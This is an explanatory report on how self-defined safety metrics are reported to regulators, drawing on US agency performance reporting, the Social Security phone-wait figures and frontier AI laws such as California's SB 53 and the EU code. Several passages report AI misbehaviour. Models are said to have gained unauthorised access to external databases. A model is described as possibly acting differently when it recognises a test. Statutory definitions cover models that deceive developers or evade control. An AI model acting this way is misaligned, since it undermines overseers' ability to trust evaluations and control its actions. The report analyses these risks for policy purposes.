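# How self-defined performance metrics should be reported to oversight bodies

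## What self-defined safety metrics are and why regulators rely on them

A self-defined safety metric is a measure of safety that an organisation designs itself and reports to the authority overseeing it. The organisation decides what to count, how to count it and, often, which value is good enough. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) largely report this way. They choose and run the tests for dangerous abilities in their models, then send or publish the results. Since the 1990s, US government agencies have reported to Congress on measures they chose themselves, so there is a record of what happens when organisations pick the measures they report on.

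A metric is a rule for turning events or test results into a number. The goal is the result that lawmakers or the overseer want, such as a model causing no catastrophic harm. A target is the value of the metric that the reporter commits to reaching or staying within. Goals and targets need separate names because a developer can meet every target and still miss the goal. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* defines a "performance goal" as a target level of performance, which is a target in the sense used here. An oversight body is a regulator, legislature, auditor or other public authority with a right to receive the report and act on it.

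A developer might report that its model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests, against a target of 95 percent. The underlying goal is that nobody gets the model's help in causing serious harm. But the developer writes the list of requests and decides whether a half-answer counts as a refusal and whether the tester gets one try or fifty. If the requests are crude, a model could score 98 percent and still help any patient attacker. Similarly, the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, reports an "average speed of answer" for its national phone line and decides when the clock starts and stops.

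With a prescribed metric, the overseer makes those decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012) describes how Congress prescribed a measure of improper payments, which are payments that should not have been made or were made in the wrong amount. A 2002 law required agencies to identify the programmes at risk, estimate the amounts and report the estimates. The agencies still did the estimating, so the line between prescribed and self-defined metrics isn't sharp. Congress can also set the target, as it did when it required the US programme against HIV/AIDS to support treatment for 2 million people by 2006.

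AI policy has also had a prescribed metric. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). Operations are fairly easy to define in a legal text, much easier than harmful requests.

### Why regulators accept them

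The simplest reason regulators rely on self-defined metrics is that the developer has the data. It knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and which ones went badly. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". They cite the European Union's AI Act as a case of regulators being caught off guard, since its early drafts did not address foundation models (the general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and many other applications). Aviation regulators can close a similar gap with sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Kolt and colleagues argue that policymakers need comparable information about advanced AI before they can assess its risks for themselves.

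Even with access, somebody in government would have to understand what the developer hands over. Kolt and colleagues call the necessary combination of technical skill, security, legal authority and independence a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. Until they do, a regulator's own tests would probably be worse than the developer's.

Evaluation methods also change faster than rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metrics that trigger legal duties, as well as to update the thresholds. A test written into a statute stays in force even after every new model passes it easily, and the legislature must vote again to change it. A developer that defines its own metrics can switch to a harder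 test, or an easier one, with its next model.

### What it costs

The price of all this is that the party under judgement chooses the yardstick. It need not lie to benefit.

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) phone line is a good example because the numbers are public. In the summer of 2025, the agency stopped publishing callback waits, among other data, and came to rely on average speed of answer, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked SSA's inspector general to examine the figures. According to the local news outlet KFGO's summary of the findings, SSA's reported average was 15.9 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average, and those who asked for a callback waited an hour and 51 minutes. The reported average was so low because SSA counted every immediate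 callback request as a wait of zero.

If those two groups make up all the callers, an average of 15.9 minutes implies that roughly 27 percent held and 73 percent took a callback. Counting the callback waits in full would raise the average to about 97 minutes.

Commissioner Frank Bisignano defended SSA's method at a House hearing, saying, "We measure it the same way every industry does" (Federal News Network, *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, 2026). The defence has some merit, since a person who hangs up and gets on with the day is better off than one who stays on hold. The agency also read the audit as a vindication. SSA (2025) announced that the inspector general had found its published metrics accurate, and that the average wait had fallen from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September.

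These claims don't contradict the critics. SSA OIG's *SSA's Telephone Metrics* states that its objective was to determine whether the metrics were accurate and how far performance had changed. A senator can receive a figure that is accurate under its own definition and still learn very little about how long a pensioner waits to speak to someone. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things*, a hostile article relaying Washington Post reporting, says that an earlier draft of the audit gave a "total wait time" of between 46 minutes and more than two hours, and that this detail was removed just before publication. If that is right, the published report left out the figure closest to what Congress wanted to know.

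Self-reporting is riskier when the reporting company has private knowledge of harm. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. They avoid attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have voluntarily published safety frameworks. They use the case to support a policy of "trust but verify", in which regulators draw on the industry's expertise and have someone independent check its safety claims.

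### The American model

The most developed public system for self-defined metrics is the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress overhauled in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010. The 1993 act was an attempt to shift attention from what federal programmes do to what they achieve.

An agency writes a strategic plan that covers several years, then publishes a performance plan every year for each activity in its budget. The performance plan sets measurable targets, lists the indicators that will show progress, and explains how the agency will check its data. The U.S. Code's *Agency performance reporting* section gives the agency 150 days after the end of the fiscal year to publish its results against the targets, along with the results of the five preceding years. If the agency missed a target, it must explain why and either give a plan and schedule for meeting it or explain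 why the target is impractical. The 2010 act also requires agencies to consult the relevant committees of Congress about their proposed goals at least every two years, and Congress can still amend or annul any of those goals.

When a programme's results are hard to quantify, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, may let an agency replace a number with written descriptions of a minimally effective programme and a successful one. The descriptions must be precise enough for an independent judge to tell whether the programme meets them. An AI regulator could allow the same for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to score.

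The agencies make most of the choices, and the law governs what they must disclose about those choices. That part of the design also applies to AI.

Its record is mixed. GAO's *Managing for Results* (1998) found major weaknesses in most of the first annual plans it covered, which did not make clear what the agencies intended to achieve. In the surveys behind GAO's *Managing For Results* (2005), federal managers had more performance measures in 2003 than in 1997 but did not report using them significantly more in running their programmes. Some targets have also remained vague. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) describes a government-wide customer service goal under which agencies were to have staff with the required skills by the end of fiscal 2024, but OMB never specified what changes in skill it wanted or how to measure them. In December 2024, Congress repealed the provisions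 that required action plans after one, two and three years of unmet goals. Agencies must still explain a missed goal, but they no longer face escalating requirements if they keep missing it. Reporting laws seem to produce figures fairly reliably, but getting an overseer to act on them is harder and depends partly on what accompanies them.

### What an overseer needs in order to decide

GAO's *Agencies' Annual Performance Plans Under the Results Act* (1998), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, is built around three questions: whether a plan gives a clear picture of intended performance, whether it explains the strategies and resources, and whether it gives confidence that the data will be credible. A legislature that allocates money needs answers to all three. A safety regulator doesn't set a developer's budget. Instead, it can accept a reported figure, question it, inspect the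 work behind it, or intervene, for example by demanding a stronger safeguard or a later release. To support those decisions, a report must have four properties: alignment with the goal, a named accountable person, disclosed data quality, and context.

An overseer who accepts a figure treats it as evidence about the goal, so the metric has to align with the goal. Otherwise, the overseer takes good results on something else as evidence of success. A commissioner answered for the Social Security Administration's phone metric in a hearing, and an audit examined its accuracy, but it still failed as evidence of how long people wait for help. Alignment therefore probably comes before any other requirement for a metric. A refusal rate measured on crude requests has the same defect if the regulator is worried about skilled attackers.

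A regulator with questions about a metric needs a named person to answer them. GAO advised agencies in 1998 to link each measure to the office responsible for making the programme work, and the 2010 act requires a named official, the "goal leader", for each target. If no one is named, a regulator's letter may go to a press or legal team. The reply then comes from someone who did not run the test and cannot change the safeguard, and the regulator has no one to hold accountable for the answer.

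Inspection is expensive, so an overseer has to choose what to inspect. It can choose better if agencies disclose where their numbers came from, who checked them and what weaknesses they have (US law lists five items to disclose). GAO gives the example of a programme that helps small businesses grow. Its figures will overstate its success if nobody collects data from businesses that took part and then failed. If the programme discloses that its data cover only surviving businesses, an inspector can go straight to the gap. Otherwise the inspector has no reason to check this figure over any other, and may well spend the visit on a sound one.

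Mistakes do the most harm when an overseer is deciding whether to intervene, and that decision depends on context: the earlier values, any change in method or coverage, and the outside factors that affected the number. To provide this context, GAO's *Agency Performance Plans* (1999) recommended baseline and trend data, along with explanations of the measures themselves. For example, government-wide estimates of improper payments rose substantially between 2004 and 2008, which GAO called a positive step because more agencies and programmes had begun to report. Of the 35 programmes that reported in all five years, 24 had lower error rates at the end than at the beginning. An overseer who acted on the total alone would have punished agencies for reporting more. A developer's count of misuse incidents can mislead in the same way, since it may rise because the safeguards got worse, because the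 number of users doubled, or because the developer began to monitor properly.

### Where the comparison with government breaks down

Federal agencies report to Congress, which funds them and can cut their budgets or rewrite their goals, though an agency with poor results can at least argue that it needs more money. A developer depends instead on customers and investors. It may lose sales if it reports a poor safety figure, and its rivals may learn how it trains its models if it reports a detailed one.

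Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for AI than it was for the American acts. Agencies publish their plans and results on public websites, with a classified appendix for matters of national defence or foreign policy, and they have no competitors to worry about. Kolt and colleagues propose giving commercially sensitive details of development and deployment only to government. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if they contribute reports of their own. They concede that the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a technique for keeping a model under control can be both a capability and a safeguard.

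AI reporting laws differ in how much they make public, but any confidential channel limits outside scrutiny. In the phone-line case, critics questioned the callback waits because SSA had once published them and then stopped. Senators and journalists can't help a regulator in this way when a developer's report is confidential, so the report itself has to contain whatever the regulator would need to doubt the number.

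## What the law requires developers to report and what it leaves to them

Since 2025, three American states and the European Union have adopted rules on what developers of the most advanced AI models must report about catastrophic risk. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York has the RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, and Illinois has SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The EU's rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. All four let the developer decide how to measure the risk, and they differ mainly in how much of the measuring a regulator sees.

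In December 2026, SB 53 and the EU rules are in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts from the same day, but need not publish a safety framework until 2028. Companies can decline to sign the EU code and demonstrate compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Act's underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The American laws are less secure because a federal statute could still displace all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation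 of frontier AI.

### What the three states require

The state laws share most of their wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Each law covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

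The laws state the goal concretely. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A developer can't observe the probability of such an event, so it has to test for something it can observe, such as whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. None of the three laws specifies a test.

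The first duty is to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer therefore picks the capability, the test for it and the result that counts as dangerous. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording may give the state grounds to reject a framework without measurable thresholds.

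A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can use its usual system card if the card contains this information. Since the law requires only summaries, a developer could apparently comply by writing that it tested the model for biological weapons risk and that the model stayed below its threshold, without giving a score. The developer's own framework also defines what counts as a substantial modification, so the developer decides which updates require a report.

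Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to help others verify claims about models. An official could load several companies' summaries into one table, but the columns wouldn't match if each company had defined its own measures. In 2027, Illinois developers must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state doesn't require until 2028. SB 53 probably closes this gap in practice, since it already requires the same companies to have a framework in California.

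Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and they report on this use confidentially. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies to the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the developer needs the agency's agreement to use a different schedule. SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments, so a developer whose framework calls for one a year would have one a year to summarise.

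SB 53 also doesn't prescribe what goes into the summary. An official could receive a one-page summary with a low risk rating but none of the tests, scores or thresholds behind it. The act gives the office no express power to demand them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced public disclosure with the confidential summaries.

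Developers have less discretion over incident reports because the statutes define a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer still judges whether an event fits the definition. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

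Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that some differences between the two laws remained after the amendments. The table includes the main ones that affect reporting.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
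| Who receives the reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Risk results for a released model | Summaries, by release | Summaries, by release | Machine-readable summaries, by release | All relevant evaluation results, normally by release; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
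| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | Summary every three months or on a schedule the agency agrees to | No separate periodic report |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Confidential material | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same, plus unredacted audit reports | Full reports to the AI Office |
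| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set in the AI Act: 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the EU code adds

When SB 53 passed, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that California developers disclose their assessments to the public, while the EU AI Act has developers disclose them directly to regulators. The European regulator also receives far more information. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer writes a Model Report for each model that poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to those risks. For each evaluation, the developer explains the tasks, the scoring,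 how it drew out the model's full abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores.

The developer must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples help the AI Office check a self-defined metric with little effort, though five will probably reveal only widespread problems. Suppose a developer reports a 98 percent refusal rate. If 40 percent of its test requests were too crude to be meaningful, five random samples would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer had instead wrongly scored 5 percent of the answers, the chance of including an error would be only 23 percent.

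The developer still chooses the metric, the method and the threshold, within some limits. For each systemic risk, it normally defines "tiers", or levels of danger, based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, the developer could not use them to detect the next dangerous improvement. The developer must justify why staying within its tiers makes the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. But the risk estimate can be qualitative, and the code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores.

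The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators. The drafters had considered using these as common measures of how well companies carried out their commitments, but told readers not to expect any in the final version and instead "sharpened the reporting" commitments. In effect, they let companies define their own metrics but asked for a fuller account of each one.

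The AI Office may still receive evaluation results late. If it considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline. The interim report must explain why the developer went ahead, but it doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so they might arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model.

### Redaction and secrecy

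A developer that publishes a document under SB 53 may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. The act doesn't require it to send the original to the Office of Emergency Services, so the regulator may see only the redacted version the public sees. New York and Illinois adopted the same rule. In Europe, the AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report unredacted, unless national security law prevents it. The European public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it may learn less than the Californian public does.

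The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the state's attorney general see each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers would also have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final act contains neither provision. The replication records would have mattered most for self-defined metrics, because an outsider who can rerun a test doesn't have to trust the developer's description of it.

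The final New York text seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use from public records requests if developers submit them under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A journalist who wanted the reports might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

### A bad metric, honestly reported

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The act exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so good faith alone doesn't protect a developer whose statement was unreasonable. New York and Illinois use nearly identical language.

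The 98 percent refusal rate on crude requests is true, so California's attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty, would have to argue that it misleads. The developer would reply that it believed in its test and that the choice was reasonable in a field without agreed methods. I expect that defence to succeed unless the attorney general can show that the developer knew the test was inadequate, perhaps from an internal memo warning that skilled attackers got through. The attorney general would most likely get such a memo from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a substantial danger.

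The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a developer that fails to publish a report, withholds an incident or breaks its own framework. If a framework commits the developer to keeping a measured value below a stated limit, the developer risks a fine whenever the value exceeds that limit. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break. The penalty therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove the precise targets that overseers need. New York's "in detail" wording and the EU code's demand for measurable tiers, however, encourage developers to be precise.

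The fines are also small. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to the legislative analysis. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, though a developer with several violations could pay it several times. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause doesn't. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

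### Is this the right way to regulate?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" policy that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules. The group has close ties to both government and developers. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined the AI developer Anthropic.

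I find this persuasive as a reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but less persuasive as a defence of summaries. The plan depends on evidence reaching the government, and a summary that omits the test, score or threshold contains little that a future lawmaker could use. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Its operative sections standardise topics and deadlines but leave the measures to each company.

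Ziosi and colleagues concede part of this when they write that California will need stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. As an example, they note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, but a developer might not have to report such an intrusion under SB 53 if it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

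Illinois partly addresses verification by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that their processes work as intended.

Industry groups, by contrast, object that such laws are too burdensome. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, warned that such laws could drive innovation elsewhere. It objected in particular to holding developers liable for what third parties do with their models. The final act at least partly addresses this by preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The complaint about burden also applies less to the final laws than to the early drafts. A company that already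 publishes a thorough system card can reuse it, and the laws don't require it to run any test it hasn't chosen.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a detailed account of a dangerous-capability test could help attackers or rivals. This is a reason to send such accounts through a confidential channel. The states already have one for internal-use reports, but they ask developers to send only summaries through it. A state might reasonably fear that its emergency office can't protect anything more sensitive, in which case it needs better security or a way for officials to read the full assessment on the developer's premises.

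### What regulators have received so far

The public will probably learn little about the confidential reports for some time. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to set up one mechanism for incident reports and another for internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It has no duty to publish anything about the internal-use summaries, even how many it received. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029, and both may include other information that the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety.

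Basic questions about California's system remained open in November 2026, including, according to Ziosi and colleagues, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but that review concerns which models and companies the law covers, not what they report.

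New York's regulator has more discretion because the RAISE Act authorises the new office to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use that power, without new legislation, to require developers to report the definition, scoring method and threshold behind each figure.

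## Choosing metrics and targets that match the regulator's goal

A developer that picks its own metrics should start from the harm the law is meant to prevent and work back to something it can measure. Starting from the numbers already at hand is easier but can have very bad results, as it did at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery.

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP's managers had taken an improving personal-injury rate as evidence that its plants were safe, but that rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded in its 2007 report that the rate did not accurately measure process safety, meaning the prevention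 of leaks, fires and explosions. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reached a similar conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries.

The injury figures could be accurate and still mislead, because falls and explosions have different causes. Handrails and protective clothing reduce injuries but don't prevent a gauge from failing. On the day of the explosion, a level indicator misled the operators and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The share of critical alarms that passed their scheduled tests would have been a better metric, since a broken alarm can contribute to an explosion. Counting explosions wouldn't have worked, because a badly run refinery can go for years without one. AI developers likewise can't measure the risk of catastrophes that have never happened by counting them.

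### From the goal to the target

The developer first states the legal goal and writes down the path that would lead to the harm, such as a cyberattack in which criminals use a model to break into large companies. It then picks which stages of that path to measure, chooses an indicator for each, and sets a target before it measures anything.

The wording of the goal affects what a developer should test. Because California's SB 53 counts only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, a developer would test whether the model can attack on its own. The EU code also covers attacks by people who use a model, so the developer would have to test how much the model helps them. This example uses the EU code's goal and SB 53's figure of $1 billion in damage.

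The developer also needs a probability, which neither set of rules supplies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the combination of severity and probability a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Here the tolerance might be a less than 1 percent chance per year that criminals using the model cause more than $1 billion in damage.

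Ideally a regulator would set that 1 percent tolerance. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours, and aircraft makers design to that limit. No AI regulator has set a comparable figure. Campos and colleagues argue that developers should meanwhile write down their own tolerance and consult the public about it. Developers who don't write one down still choose one implicitly when they decide which safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

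Next comes the path. The table splits the attack into steps and gives something the developer could measure at each.

| Step in the attack | What the developer could measure |
|---|---|
| Criminals obtain the use of the model | How hard it is to steal the model; how quickly the developer bans criminal accounts |
| They get past its safeguards | Share of skilled testers who obtain forbidden help |
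| The model finds a weakness and builds a working attack | Share of realistic attack tasks it completes with safeguards off |
| The criminals enter a company's network and spread through it | Share of simulated company networks that testers compromise with the model's help |
| The attack causes over $1 billion in damage | Very little directly; reports of crimes that involved AI |

The developer should measure the steps where the model makes the most difference to the criminals and where the developer can observe the result. That favours the middle three rows. The last step depends mostly on the victim's backups and on luck, although the developer should revise its estimates if it learns of more AI-assisted crime.

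Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, is the convenient indicator for the third row, but it doesn't measure what a regulator wants to know, which is how many more successful attacks to expect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model has a success rate of 53 percent on Cybench, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model doesn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it is no better than the best existing models. But if those models are already dangerous, another like them is dangerous too, and the comparison doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed.

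Campos and colleagues propose defining the harm first and then designing a test for it. The developer would survey cybersecurity experts over several rounds, asking which tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would become the benchmark. The experts may be wrong, but their benchmark ties a score to a specific increase in risk, so other experts can dispute that link.

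An organisation has to set its target before it knows the result, because people lower targets they are about to miss. In fiscal 2001, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aimed to receive 42 million individual tax returns electronically. When midyear data indicated it would fall short, it lowered the target to 40 million. GAO's *IRS Needs to Further Refine Its Tax Filing Season Performance Measures* (2002) criticises the change as possibly distorting the assessment and making it less objective. A developer with a finished model and a release date would be under more pressure than the IRS was. Campos and colleagues therefore put most of this work before the final training run, when the developer can predict roughly how capable the model will be and still has time to build safeguards.

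### Pairing risk thresholds with control targets

A key risk indicator measures how large a source of risk is. In AI, the most important ones measure what a model can do. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. In the cyberattack example, the share of attack tasks the model completes with its safeguards off is a risk indicator, and the share of testers who get past the safeguards is a control indicator.

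Campos and colleagues argue that developers must set thresholds for risk and control indicators in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches a given value, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Once the developer has fixed its risk tolerance and the risk threshold, these determine the minimum control target.

For example, suppose 20 criminal groups a year seriously try to use the model, and its full help would give each an extra 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Without safeguards, there is roughly an 18 percent chance of at least one such attack in a year. To bring that down to 1 percent, the safeguards must stop 95 percent of the groups. If the next model is better at hacking and would give each group an extra 2 percent chance, the safeguards must stop 97.5 percent of them to keep the risk at 1 percent. A developer that kept its 95 percent target could meet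 it and still have about twice the risk it said it would accept.

The control indicator has to count groups of attackers, because the same calculation uses groups. A 98 percent refusal rate sounds better than either target, but it counts requests. If a group can try 50 times, and each try has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the group has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests never work, but the developer still has to measure whether persistent attackers succeed.

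Control indicators can cover more than refusals. Campos and colleagues distinguish containment, which keeps people from stealing a model and the model from escaping, from deployment measures, which limit what users can do with it. Containment matters even if a model refuses every harmful request, because a thief who has the weights can remove its safety training. A third group, assurance processes, would provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. They note that nobody had demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees by early 2025. They say a developer that can't meet the required control target must pause development until it can.

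Their example pairs a score of 60 percent on Cybench with a particular level of security against theft, to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1 percent. They label the example fictional and concede that linking capabilities to risk in this way remains difficult. The weakest inputs are the number of attackers and the value of the model's help, and an error in either causes an error in the control target. This is a good reason to leave a safety margin and publish the assumptions, but not to skip the calculation, because a developer that picks a 95 percent target without it is making the same assumptions without stating them.

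### Testing the measure itself

GAO's review of the IRS also offers a way to examine a developer's chosen metric. GAO assessed 53 measures of the agency's tax-season service against nine attributes of successful measures. The five most relevant to AI are linkage, clarity, a measurable target, objectivity and balance. GAO cautions that a measure lacking one of the nine attributes isn't necessarily useless. The IRS rejected 6 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

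Linkage means that a measure is aligned with the organisation's goals and that staff understand the connection. GAO could not verify the links between the IRS's goals and its measures because the agency had not documented all of them. For a developer, this documentation is a written account of each step in the reasoning from a harm to the indicator used to track it. A regulator who receives it can dispute a particular step, such as the assumption that a hacking exercise resembles a company's network.

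A measure is clear if its name and definition match the way the organisation calculates it. The IRS defined one measure as the percentage of callers who reached a representative within a set time, but its formula left out callers who got a busy signal or hung up. "Refusal rate" can mislead in the same way if a developer leaves out conversations where the model first refused and later complied. GAO calls a target measurable if it is numerical. Without a numerical target, nobody can tell whether performance meets expectations.

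An objective metric is free from significant bias or manipulation. The people who ran the IRS's telephone satisfaction survey could tell a representative too early that a call was part of the survey, which gave the representative a chance to be nicer to that caller. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) acknowledges that an AI system may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. In xAI's alignment tests of Grok 4.20, the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested 9 percent of the time, and xAI notes that it may have had other suspicions it didn't express. Any figure for a model's honesty or restraint should therefore be reported with how often the model seemed to recognise the test.

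A set of measures should be balanced. The IRS's walk-in offices had 14 measures but none for timeliness or cost, which could lead managers to neglect both. Developers need balanced measures too. Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful requests in chat, even when testers used known tricks to get around its training. But its violation rate was 30 percent on AgentHarm, a test that gives models explicitly malicious tasks to carry out with software tools. A regulator who saw only the chat figure would think the safeguards were nearly perfect.

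### What twelve developers have committed to

Few developers have published anything close to a full path from goal to target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria derived from the work of Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved science.

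The assessment covers indicators and targets under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17 percent and the highest was OpenAI's 28 percent. The developers' best practices combined scored only 39 percent, the lowest combined score among the assessment's four parts, which suggests that developers have the least to copy from one another in this area.

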